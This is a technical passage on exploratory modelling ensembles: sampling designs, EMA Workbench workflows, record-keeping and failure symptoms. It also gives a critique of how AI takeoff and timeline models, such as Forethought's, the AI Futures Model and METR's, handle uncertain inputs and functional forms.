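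Adaptive runs also distort the share of runs that meet a given condition. Suppose 70 of 100 space-filling runs meet the efficiency condition. If the analyst adds 200 runs along the boundary and half of them meet it, the overall share falls to 57 percent, although the model has not changed.

The simplest remedy is to calculate each regime's share from the space-filling runs alone. Another is to scatter many random points through the box and count how many fall on each side of the refined boundary. The second method uses all the runs but relies on the surrogate.

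Weighting the runs is a third option, but it requires knowing how densely the design placed runs at each point. The straddle rule doesn't provide this density because it always picks the point with the highest score. The density is easy to calculate if the analyst draws the extra runs at random from a fixed region. For example, suppose 500 runs cover the whole box evenly and another 500 cover only a region that fills a fifth of it. Runs inside the region are six times as dense as those outside, so each should count one sixth as much.

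## Software and records for a repeatable ensemble

An ensemble built in stages is easy to misread if nobody recorded which runs came from the space-filling design and which from a boundary search. Free software now automates most of the steps in building an ensemble, but it uses default settings for many choices, and those defaults change.

### Tools by job

The EMA Workbench is a Python library that supports every step from sampling to scenario discovery. Kwakkel designed it to treat any simulation model as a function, with inputs and outcomes organized by the XLRM scheme. A short piece of code, called a wrapper, passes the inputs to the model and collects the outcomes, so analysts don't have to rewrite models built in other software. Ready-made wrappers exist for Excel, Vensim (for models of stocks and flows) and NetLogo (for models of many interacting individuals). Version 3.0.0 came out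 in March 2026, according to piwheels' release list, *ema-workbench*.

Rhodium, also a Python package, is for many-objective robust decision making, which searches for policies that balance several goals and then tests them across many futures. In March 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "multiobjective" keyword*, a package index, listed one maintainer for Rhodium and no release in the previous year. EMA Workbench's *Alternative packages* describes the PRIM code in Rhodium's family of packages as a very dated copy of the Workbench's own. The Workbench's developers wrote that description and are not neutral, but the release dates support their claim that the Workbench is more actively maintained.

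OpenMORDM does a similar job in R and adds interactive charts that run in a web browser. Its package description, *A library for multiobjective robust decision making (MORDM) and visualizing high-dimensional datasets* (Hadka, 2015), lists version 1.0. A newer R package, FoRDM (2026), applies the same approach only to forest management.

Other tools handle a single step. SciPy, the standard scientific library for Python, generates Latin hypercubes, Sobol' points and Halton points. R's lhs package builds random and optimized Latin hypercubes. SALib, in Python, produces designs for sensitivity analysis and calculates the indices from the results.

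The R package sdtoolkit implements PRIM and was last published in February 2014, according to RDocumentation's *sdtoolkit* (2014). Uncertain Futures, a guide to such methods, describes how the package's main function takes the user through a series of questions and plots the trade-off between coverage and density.

| Tool | Language | Designs | Analysis | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA Workbench 3.0.0 | Python | Latin hypercube, random, full grid; sensitivity designs through SALib | PRIM, CART, ranking of inputs | Needs Python 3.12; older scripts may need changes |
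| Rhodium 1.4.0 | Python | Latin hypercube, random | Policy search, PRIM, CART, sensitivity | One maintainer, few recent releases |
| OpenMORDM 1.0 | R | Sampled futures for testing policies | Policy search, PRIM, CART, charts | Version dates from 2015 |
| SALib | Python | Sobol', Morris (elementary effects), FAST | Sensitivity indices | Most methods need their own design |
| SciPy | Python | Latin hypercube, Sobol', Halton | Discrepancy of a design | Does not manage model runs |
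| lhs | R | Latin hypercubes | None | Designs only |
| sdtoolkit 2.33-1 | R | None | PRIM | No update since 2014 |

For a new study in Python, the Workbench is the obvious choice, and SciPy can generate designs that need special options. An R user can combine lhs and sdtoolkit but has to write the code that runs the model.

### The SIE model in the Workbench

This sketch builds a 1,000-run ensemble of the SIE model on linear axes and searches it with PRIM. Its commands follow the EMA Workbench tutorial *Open exploration*.

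```
def sie_returns(g_nu, g_R, g_h, s, k, sigma):
    return {"r_E": g_nu / g_R,
            "r_C": k * s * g_h / ((1 - sigma) * g_R)}

model = Model("sie", function=sie_returns)
model.uncertainties = [
    RealParameter("g_nu", 0.42, 2.02),
    RealParameter("g_R", 0.64, 1.15),
    RealParameter("g_h", 1.57, 2.36),
    RealParameter("s", 0.31, 0.71),
    RealParameter("k", 0.52, 1.87),
    RealParameter("sigma", 0, 0.83)]
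model.outcomes = [ScalarOutcome("r_E"), ScalarOutcome("r_C")]

with MultiprocessingEvaluator(model) as evaluator:
    results = evaluator.perform_experiments(scenarios=1000)
save_results(results, "sie_1000.tar.gz")

# In a separate script:
experiments, outcomes = load_results("sie_1000.tar.gz")
is_sie = (outcomes["r_E"] > 1) & (outcomes["r_C"] > 1)
box = prim.Prim(experiments, is_sie).find_box()
```

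1. **Wrap the model.** The function takes six numbers and returns the two returns. It's worth testing alone first: at the baseline inputs, it should give 1.07 and 3.47.
2. **Declare the inputs and outcomes.** To sample g_R on a logarithmic axis, the analyst can declare ln g_R, from −0.446 to 0.140, and take the exponential inside the function.
3. **Choose the sampler.** The sketch gives only a number of runs, so the Workbench uses a Latin hypercube. If the model also had policy levers, the Workbench would run every policy in every future. In the tutorial, 1,000 futures and five policies make 5,000 runs.
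4. **Run in parallel.** The evaluator divides the runs among several processes on one computer. The tutorial's 5,000 runs took about 20 seconds with nine processes. Another evaluator spreads the work over a cluster.
5. **Save, then analyze.** The Workbench writes an archive of CSV files (plain-text tables) and metadata. EMA Workbench's *Best practices* strongly recommends separate scripts for running and analyzing, so a change to the analysis doesn't touch the runs.

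For models that read and write files, the Workbench copies the model's whole working folder for each parallel process and puts the copies next to the script. If the script is in that folder, the copies can fill a hard disk within minutes. Keeping the model files in a separate folder from the script prevents this.

The "Sobol" sampler option can also surprise users by performing many more runs than they request. In the tutorial, a request for 1,024 futures produces 12,288 runs. SALib's design for Sobol' indices takes pairs of points and adds copies in which the two points exchange one input, so N requested futures with d inputs require N(2d + 2) runs. The same request for the SIE model, which has six inputs, would produce 14,336 runs with at most 2,048 different values of each input.

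Those repeats are needed to calculate the indices but are wasteful for exploration. An analyst who wants 1,024 plain Sobol' points can generate them in SciPy and give them to the Workbench as a ready-made list.

### What to save

Ecological Forecasting Initiative's *Reproducible Forecasting Workflows* distinguishes repeatability, where the same person or tool gets the same result again, from reproducibility, where independent groups using the same methods agree. Reproducibility depends on repeatability, and for an ensemble both depend on records like these:

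| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | Code version, fixed constants, versions of Python and all libraries |
| Ranges | Bounds of each input, their sources, and whether the axis is linear or logarithmic |
| Sampler | Library, type of design, number of points, and options such as scrambling |
| Seeds | The number that starts the random generator for the design and, if the model itself is random, for each run |
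| Design table | Every input value at full precision, with a run number and the batch it belongs to |
| Run status | Finished, failed or stopped for taking too long, with any error message |
| Outcomes | The raw numbers, such as r_E and r_C, as well as any yes-or-no labels |
| Rules | Outcome thresholds, and the reasons for discarding any runs |
| PRIM | Settings, the full peeling trajectory, the chosen box and the reason for choosing it |

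A seed can't replace the design table, because a later version of the sampler may produce different points from the same seed. The table also needs little storage, roughly 100 kilobytes for 1,024 runs and six inputs.

Full precision matters when saving the design. Rounding the SIE design to two decimals leaves only 161 different values of g_ν and 52 of g_R across 1,000 runs, so the saved table is no longer a Latin hypercube.

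Analysts can easily leave out why they chose a box. In the tutorial, PRIM looks for futures of the Lake Problem in which pollution stays low. By default, it returns a box with 66 percent coverage and 98 percent density. The tutorial then examines an earlier box on the same trajectory, with 88 percent coverage and 82 percent density. Both boxes restrict two inputs. A reader who sees only one of them can't tell whether the analyst preferred coverage or density, or just accepted the default.

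### Faults and their symptoms

If the software drops failed runs, the results may still look complete. A run can fail by returning an error or a non-numeric value, crashing the program, or never finishing. Suppose the growth equation x′ = g × x^(1+ε) is run 1,000 times for ten years each, with g spread evenly from 0.25 to 1 and ε from 0 to 0.5. In about 630 runs, x becomes infinite. If all of those runs crash and the software drops them, the remaining 370 would not show that x can become infinite within ten years.

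The row count shows the loss, and a scatter plot of g against ε has an empty corner where both are high. EMA Workbench's *ema_exceptions* describes an error type for failed runs that includes the inputs responsible. Other programs may report less. In the forum thread *Apparent bug in BehaviorSpace's new 'Run metrics when'*, a user of NetLogo's experiment tool asked for its output files to flag runs with errors.

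Software updates can change how a design is sampled. Version 3.0 of the EMA Workbench rebuilt its sampling code on SciPy, according to its *Changelog*, and version 2.3 had already replaced one SALib sampler with another. The results alone may not reveal such a change. The share of runs that meet the efficiency condition typically differs by about 1 percentage point between two Latin hypercubes of 1,000 runs, so a shift from 70.3 to 69.4 percent looks like ordinary sampling error. Regenerating the design and comparing it with the saved table, value by value, shows whether the design has changed.

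The analysis can also change between software versions. Version 2.2 changed a setting in the random forest that ranks the inputs, so the same runs may give a different ranking.

Parallel processes that start from the same random seed draw the same points. If ten processes each draw 100 random points this way, the ensemble has 1,000 rows but only 100 different points, and the usual formula gives a standard error about 3.2 times too small. Counting duplicate rows will reveal the repetition.

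Duplicates are harder to notice when the model is random. In the Lake Problem, natural pollution varies by chance, so Kwakkel averaged 150 repetitions for each set of inputs. If all 150 used the same seed, they would be identical, and the average would be no better than a single repetition. An analyst can detect this error by checking whether the spread between repetitions is exactly zero.

Some analysts use the same random numbers for every policy to make comparisons fairer, so the record should include whether any sharing was intentional. Version 3.4 of Mesa, a Python library for models of interacting individuals, introduced explicit control over the seeds of repeated runs.

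If someone sorts the SIE design by g_ν and keeps only the first 700 of 1,000 rows, the highest remaining value of g_ν is about 1.54 instead of 2.02. The efficiency condition then holds in 58 percent of the rows instead of the correct 70 percent. Comparing each column's minimum and maximum with its declared range reveals the error.

A related error is pairing inputs with the wrong outcomes. Parallel runs finish in an unpredictable order, and a program that saves outcomes as they arrive may attach them to the wrong rows. Important inputs then seem to have no effect. Saving each outcome with its run number prevents this, and rerunning ten randomly chosen rows is a quick test for it.

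Before version 2.4 of the Workbench, released in April 2023, a bug could cause PRIM to modify the input table during the analysis, so an ensemble saved afterward might contain altered inputs. A follow-up release fixed a second bug that applied the wrong data types when reloading results. Such a bug could, for example, turn numbered categories into ordinary numbers, which PRIM would then treat as ordered. Saving the ensemble before the analysis protects against the first bug, and comparing the reloaded table with the original catches the second.

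Some errors are obvious to anyone who reads the log. The tutorial's log shows 12,497,500 cases of interest among 5,000 runs. That number is the sum of the integers from 0 to 4,999, so the program apparently added row numbers instead of counting cases. The error seems to affect only the message, because the coverage and density are consistent with 479 cases.

### Ensembles that others can use

Kwakkel's Lake Problem study is a good example of a shared ensemble. It combined four randomly generated pollution policies with 1,000 futures, for 4,000 runs. The article lists the ranges and default values of the five uncertain inputs and shows the commands for each step. The source code and data are on GitHub.

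Even so, the article alone is not enough to rebuild the results. It gives the default benefit from polluting as 0.04, while the Workbench's tutorial sets the same constant to 0.41 in another version of the model. Someone who copied the wrong value would get different economic results even if they reproduced the design perfectly. Kwakkel also wrote for Python 2.7 and 3.5, and version 3.0 of the Workbench is not fully compatible with older scripts, so repeating the study requires either the old software or some rewriting.

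Saved results stay usable longer than code. As ter Horst and colleagues note, Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested their changes to PRIM on biofuel data that Bryant and Lempert had created six years earlier, so they didn't need to rerun the biofuel model.

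## How AI takeoff and timeline models treat uncertain inputs today

Timeline models estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, and takeoff models estimate how quickly it will improve afterward. Most modelers in this field use probability-weighted Monte Carlo and report the share of runs in which AI passes a milestone by a given date.

An early example is the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson published in 2023. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website for exploring the model, summarizes 10,000 random draws of the inputs. It repeats the draws with a more aggressive distribution for the computing power needed to automate all work, and includes a sensitivity analysis labeled "superficial". With Davidson's original inputs, the model gives a date of around 2040 for human-level AI. The same equations give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when run with newer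 figures for computing power and algorithms.

### Davidson and Houlden's takeoff model

Davidson and Houlden's model starts when AI has just taken over all AI research. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), this means that a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The model holds computing hardware fixed and calculates how quickly software improves from there. It has three main inputs:

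| Input | Range | Median | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 to 32 times | 8 | Surveys of researchers, estimates of specific gains, a simple economic model |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Past growth of research effort and software efficiency, with adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) | About 10 | Comparison with human learning, plus guesses about gains beyond it |

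The team drew these inputs from log-uniform distributions, which are flat on a logarithmic axis. A fourth, less important input, p, reflects duplicated effort among researchers working in parallel.

Each run then proceeds in doublings of software:

1. Set the first doubling time. Software had recently doubled about every three months, so an eightfold speed-up gives 11 days.
2. Double the software and add the doubling time to the clock.
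3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)).
4. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limits of software.
5. Return to step 2.

In step 3, the exponent is zero when r = 1, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Successive doublings take less time when r is above 1 and more time when it is below 1. Suppose p is 0.3 and r stays constant. If r is 2, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into less than four months. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the last, and the eightfold initial speed-up is gone after ten doublings. The threshold at r = 1 corresponds to the efficiency condition in Tadepalli's SIE model.

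Because of step 4, even a run that starts above the threshold eventually slows down. If r starts at r₀, progress accelerates only for the first fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings between the starting point and the limits. That fraction is one sixth at the median r₀ of 1.2 and 72 percent at the top of the range.

The main result is a probability of about 60 percent that software improvements alone will compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 percent that they will compress ten or more. A year of progress here means the combined progress from hardware and software in a year at recent rates. In the model, half of recent progress comes from software, so achieving three years of progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

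These probabilities depend on the choice of axis, as the SIE shares did. With log-uniform draws, r exceeds 1 in 58 percent of runs. Spreading r evenly on a linear axis over the same range would raise this share to 81 percent. Sampling 1/r evenly instead would lower it to 33 percent, where 1/r is the number of times research effort must double to double software. Forethought's empirical evidence gives some reason to center r near 1.2, but the log-uniform shape is a convention.

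The other two inputs, the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits, also affect the headline results. A large initial speed-up can deliver three years of progress in one year even if r is below 1 and progress is slowing. Ten years of progress in one year is harder, because Forethought equates ten years of progress with about ten orders of magnitude of improvement. In about half of the draws, the limits are closer than that, which rules out ten years whatever the other inputs are. Forethought is least certain about the distance to the limits.

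Some inputs, such as the initial speed-up, are only loosely tied to data. Five AI researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would be, and the geometric mean of their answers was 5 times, or 10 times for software. When they instead estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the mean rose to 14 times, or 28 for software. The range of 2 to 32 covers both figures, but asking the same few people in a different way nearly tripled the estimate.

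Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers. Its broad conclusion held when it changed the model's structure so that developers had to retrain models from scratch, and when it made automation increase gradually. But the formula for research output always lets extra AI labor make up for a fixed supply of computing power, and the random draws don't vary that assumption.

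### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model came out in December 2025. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, built it to cover both timelines and takeoff. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 inputs and offers an alternative with eight. The larger model describes a chain of three stages:

1. **Coding.** AI automates a growing share of coding tasks as its effective compute rises. Effective compute is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The stage ends with the Automated Coder, at which point a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
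2. **Research taste.** This is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher.
3. **Superintelligence.** AI now does all the research on AI, until its lead over the best humans is twice their own lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The same growth equation applies throughout:

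dS/dt = (research taste × experiment throughput) × S^(1−β)

where S is software efficiency and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Experiment throughput combines coding labor with computing power for experiments. Once coding labor is abundant, the supply of computing power limits throughput, so further acceleration has to come mostly from better taste.

Taste can sustain an acceleration by itself if, as software gets better, taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. This happens in 38 percent of simulations using the inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. It doesn't happen at Lifland's median values, where each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20 percent longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving.

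Each forecaster supplies separate distributions for the inputs, and the program draws from them at random. The team linked inputs so that fast progress in coding tends to occur with fast progress in research taste. The team describes only some of the values as based on data and the rest as intuitive guesses. One guess, for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labor, has a 90 percent interval of 2 to 201 times.

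The arrival of the Automated Coder depends most on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. Three especially important inputs are how fast the horizon doubles now, whether each doubling is easier than the last, and how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. Changing only the second input can move the arrival from 2028 to 2049, according to METR. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how much research taste AI gains as effective compute grows.

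### How the forecasts changed

New evidence about these inputs moved the forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one after seeing what a new model could do.

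In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also changed its model's structure. The forecasters had concluded that nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, so they added two alternatives to the time-horizon method. One is based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each forecaster now weights the three methods, and the program combines the results. This treats uncertainty about structure as another probability distribution, whereas an exploratory design would use a switch to select the method and report each version separately.

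A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. If U is today's uplift, U* the uplift of an Automated Coder and D the time in which (uplift − 1) doubles, the wait is

D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Each of the other rows in this table replaces one of those values with another figure from the same update.

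| Inputs | Wait for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 months |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months, from employee surveys | 15 months |
| Uplift of 1.04 today, near Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 months |

Today's uplift, which experiments can measure, matters much more than the required uplift, which nobody can observe yet. This makes the uplift method more useful than the time-horizon method for deciding what data to collect.

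All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weak support, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing uplift inputs for the full model. The team acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

The published forecasts also include adjustments made after the simulations, so analyzing only the model's runs will not reproduce them. The model gave an Automated Coder a 70 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought these probabilities were too high and lowered them to 60 and 80 percent. For takeoff, Halstead gave each run a 25 percent chance of having a minimum length of six months, to allow for delays that the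 equations leave out.

### GATE

GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, covers the wider economy. It divides work into tasks, which AI automates as computing power grows and algorithms improve. The resulting economic growth feeds back into AI progress, an effect the AI Futures Model leaves out.

Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, which depend on the chosen equations and inputs. It considers the model most useful for studying the general dynamics of automation, and trusts its numbers much less. Exploratory modelers treat a single run similarly.

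But GATE would be harder to explore than the other models. It has many inputs, and Epoch AI warns that errors in its optimization make the results unreliable for some input ranges. A space-filling design would put runs in those ranges too, and an analyst using a search algorithm such as PRIM could mistake a numerical failure for a real change in the model's behavior. The analyst would first have to find where the unreliable runs occur.

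### The choice of growth equation

Random draws usually vary the numbers in an equation but not its form. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the form can determine what kinds of growth a model is able to produce. Many takeoff models reduce to a power law, in which the level of AI capability A grows at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^r

This is the growth equation that Li and colleagues used, with r in place of 1 + ε. This r is different from Forethought's. Any exponent above 1 makes A infinite at a finite time, so the equation can't represent growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

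Such growth is possible with other equations. In general, if dA/dt = f(A) and f(A) is always positive, the time needed to reach infinity from a starting level A₀ is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Growth is faster than exponential whenever f(A)/A rises without limit, but A becomes infinite in finite time only if this integral is finite. For f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite, and A grows as a double exponential, A₀ raised to the power e^t. This eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date.

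Data may not distinguish a power law from a multiple of A log A. Suppose AI capability, A, grows at a rate of 0.5 a year when A is 10 and 1.5 a year when A is 1,000. Both forms can match these two observations exactly, and their growth rates never differ by more than 16 percent in between. But after A passes 1,000, it becomes infinite within 2.8 years under the power law, while it reaches only about 320,000 in that time under the other equation.

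Ord argues that if the form of the function is uncertain, A log A deserves some probability of its own. One could object that A log A is a very special case, just as an exponent of exactly 1 is in a power law, but he says this assumes the power law is correct and only its exponent is unknown.

Ord also emphasizes generation time, the time from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. Unless generation time shrinks toward zero, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, so A stays finite however large each improvement is. Li and colleagues proved a similar result for a delay in their growth equation. The AI Futures Project added retraining time to its model in August 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

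As Ord notes, nobody in this field seems to expect a literal infinity. The modelers use these equations to describe the part of a trajectory before some limit takes over. The form of the equation still matters within that part, so an ensemble that varies only the exponent understates the uncertainty. Ord also points out that many of the models measure A by efficiency, so they cover an explosion in the amount of AI labor but not an increase in its intelligence.

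### The dispute over AI 2027

The functional form was also at the center of a dispute about the timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025. The forecasters gave about 40 percent weight to a "superexponential" curve for the time horizon. Its first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

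4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, regardless of its starting point or the horizon the milestone requires. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date for superhuman coding was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

A computational physicist who went through the code in 2025 made several objections:

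- The 10 percent figure had a large influence on the results, but it had little justification and no uncertainty range in the original version.
- A different accelerating curve with three fitted numbers matched METR's data about equally well. It gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, when the *AI 2027* type of curve was infinite.
- Run backward, the formula for AI's effect on research speed put progress in 2022 at about 0.6 of its 2024 pace. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 percent faster.
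- The write-up fitted a curve to benchmark scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had set themselves.

The physicist concluded that there was too little data to support so many inputs, and that a model's complexity can obscure the guesses that determine its result.

The modelers accepted some of these points. They corrected parts of the write-up, dropped one argument for the accelerating curve and agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's runs. Lifland, who had worked on the model, said that the fitted benchmark curve had informed the dates, though the program did not use it directly. The modelers had tried adding uncertainty to the 10 percent figure, which seemed to make little difference. They still defended a substantial chance that horizons would grow at an accelerating rate, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would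 arguably have an infinite horizon.

The forecasters responded most strongly with a new model in December 2025. While building it, they found that the old one had not properly modeled diminishing returns to research and had a bug in its estimates of AI's early contribution. At median inputs, the new model put superhuman coding about five years later than the old accelerating curve did. The forecasters attributed about two of those years to a smaller effect from early automation and one to including computing power for experiments. They said better modeling had changed their views more than new data had.

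That history supports the objection to the functional forms more than it supports any particular forecast. The first model's probability intervals reflected uncertainty about its inputs, but a large error came from its structure.

### Monte Carlo with guessed inputs

A broader objection is that thousands of random draws make guesses look like measurements. With 10,000 draws, Forethought's probability of about 60 percent would have a sampling error of half a percentage point. But the share of runs with r above 1 can be anywhere from 33 to 81 percent depending on the axis, and more draws would not narrow that range.

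The modelers mostly agree that their inputs are uncertain, and Forethought lists "garbage in, garbage out" as a limitation. They argue that everyone who thinks about AI timelines relies on guesses, and that a model makes those guesses explicit so that others can dispute them. The AI Futures Project and Forethought both let website visitors enter their own values. The modelers also argue that a model can show which disagreements matter, and the AI Futures forecasters say they found it hard to combine so many considerations without one.

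These are good reasons to build the models, but they support publishing maps of which inputs lead to which outcomes at least as strongly as they support publishing probabilities. A visitor who changes a few inputs by hand sees one slice of the 33-dimensional input space at a time. Someone who rejects the forecasters' distributions would learn more from knowing which ranges of inputs lead to a takeoff of under a year.

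The AI Futures forecasters selected the simulations in which superhuman coding arrived in 2027 and found that 35 percent of them had a very strong feedback loop from research taste, compared with 17 percent of all simulations. Scenario discovery extends this kind of filtering to every input and searches for the cutoffs automatically. Some of the association the forecasters found comes from correlations they had built into the inputs, so a search of the same draws would partly reproduce their assumptions.

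### Proposals for exploratory modeling in AI governance

Several people have proposed using exploratory modeling to prepare AI policy. One proposal, developed from a 2022 conference talk, is to use agent-based models, in which simulated governments, companies and users follow their own rules and interact. The analyst would organize the inputs with the XLRM scheme, simulate tens of thousands of futures and search for policies that do well on several measures at once.

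A more practical 2026 proposal suggests an open-source model built with software such as the EMA Workbench, or a consultancy that would adapt one for individual think tanks. PRIM would find the futures in which a policy fails, and the think tank would prepare a response and choose warning signs to watch for. According to the proposal, nobody was known to be doing this for AI governance at the time. It lists the think tanks' limited capacity to take part as a major risk.

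The earlier proposal's claim that expected-utility reasoning is virtually useless under deep uncertainty is too strong, since evaluating policies with mixed effects still requires probabilities of some kind. Both proposals also start with an ambitious subject, because a model of governments, supply chains and public opinion would have far more disputed equations than a model of software growth.

No published study appears to have run a space-filling ensemble on a model of AI takeoff or timelines and then used scenario discovery to find which regions of the input space lead to particular outcomes. The closest work does only part of this. Tadepalli measured each input's influence with Sobol' indices, but used random draws and did not search for regions with PRIM or CART. The Full Takeoff Model, the AI Futures Model and METR's eight-input alternative all include random draws and some form of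 sensitivity analysis.

An analyst could try the missing step on existing models. Forethought has published its simulation code, and its draws already cover the ranges of the three main inputs evenly on a log scale. PRIM would need only a table of those inputs and their outcomes. The AI Futures Model would need a new sampling design, because its draws cluster around each forecaster's best guesses and leave few runs where several inputs are extreme at once.

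## Running a space-filling ensemble on an AI timeline model

Thomas Kwa's timeline model forecasts when AI will be able to do 99 percent of AI research and development. METR published it in February 2026 as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, and it is small enough to explore thoroughly. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it and based the inputs on educated guesses.

### The two equations

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, C the supply of computing power, L the number of human researchers and f the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The model is

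dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

In the first equation, people work only on the tasks AI cannot do. When AI has automated 99 percent of tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labor as it would without AI. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labor and compute, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

The second equation is an S-shaped curve. C × S is effective compute, E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and 1/v is the slowness of automation. To go from 50 to 73 percent automation, effective compute must grow 4.5-fold if 1/v is 1.5, and 67-fold if it is 4.2.

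| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026, f | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Labor's share of the returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further improvement, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Growth of L | 2-fold a year until 2029, then 10 percent a year |
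| Growth of C | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slowing from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Only the first five inputs have ranges. METR drew each from a triangular distribution, whose density rises in a straight line from zero at the lower bound to a peak, then falls in a straight line to zero at the upper bound. The note plots 40 of the resulting trajectories. It also shows how the median date changes with each input while the others vary at random.

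The median date for 99 percent automation is late 2032 in the note's summary but mid-2032 further down. Raising β or 1/v delays automation most. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level in most trajectories.

### An outcome that can vary

An analyst cannot use this model to find where a software intelligence explosion begins, because none begins within the published parameter ranges. When f is close to 1, the share of tasks left to people shrinks in proportion to (C × S)^(−v). If hardware and the number of researchers stay fixed, S then grows at a rate proportional to S^(1−β+αv), which accelerates only if αv/β exceeds 1. This ratio runs from 0.02 to 0.78 across the published ranges.

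The ratio is the same quantity as the capability returns in the SIE model, with no substitution between tasks. Tadepalli's baseline for those returns is 3.45. Much of the gap comes from METR's assumptions that compute accounts for at least 65 percent of the returns to research and that easy tasks cannot substitute for hard ones. A thousand runs of METR's model would all show no explosion because of the input ranges and the equations. The date of 99 percent automation is a better outcome to measure because it varies between runs.

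### A check by hand

Suppose AI has automated 37.5 percent of tasks, the middle of the range. The odds f/(1 − f) are then 0.6, and they must reach 99. In the second equation the odds equal (C × S / E)^v, so the logarithm of effective compute has to rise by ln(99/0.6)/v, or 5.1/v. If software keeps improving 5-fold a year and compute keeps growing 2.6-fold, then each year effective compute grows 13-fold and its logarithm rises by 2.57.

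| 1/v | Growth needed in effective compute | Years at constant growth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,100-fold | 3.0 | Early 2029 |
| 2.85 | 2-million-fold | 5.7 | Late 2031 |
| 4.2 | 2-billion-fold | 8.4 | Mid-2034 |

This ignores everything that changes the growth rate. Automation and additional compute speed up research, β slows it down, and compute and hiring both grow more slowly after 2029. The published median is about a year later than the middle row, so together these effects delay the date at middle values.

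They can be included with a little more work. If S starts at 1, dividing the first equation by S^(1−β) and integrating gives

S^β = 1 + β × ln 5 × ∫ R(t)/R(0) dt

where R is research output, the product of the labor and compute terms. Evaluating the integral in half-year steps, with the other three inputs at their midpoints, gives the dates below. The calculation ends the 2.6-fold growth in compute at the start of 2029 and uses 2-fold growth for that year.

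| 1/v | β | 99 percent automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.85 | 0.65 | Early 2033 |
| 2.85 | 1.0 | Mid-2035 |
| 3.6 | 0.65 | Late 2035 |
| 3.6 | 0.9 | Early 2038 |
| 4.2 | 0.65 | Early 2038 |
| 4.2 | 0.3 | Late 2032 |

The first row is close to the published median, which suggests that the calculation follows the model reasonably well.

### Do late dates need two extreme inputs?

METR concludes that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and a high β. It bases this on the note's one-input plots, in which the median date reaches 2036 only when 1/v is above 3.6 and is still 2034 when β is 0.9.

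The corner of the box where 1/v is above 3.6 and β is above 0.9 takes up 0.6/2.7 of the 1/v range and 0.1/0.7 of the β range, or 3.2 percent of the box. A uniform design of 1,000 runs would put about 32 there. If the triangular distributions are symmetric, the corner gets about 0.4 percent of draws, so a set of 40 draws would miss it 85 percent of the time. The note does not give the peaks of the triangles, so an analyst should check them in the accompanying notebook.

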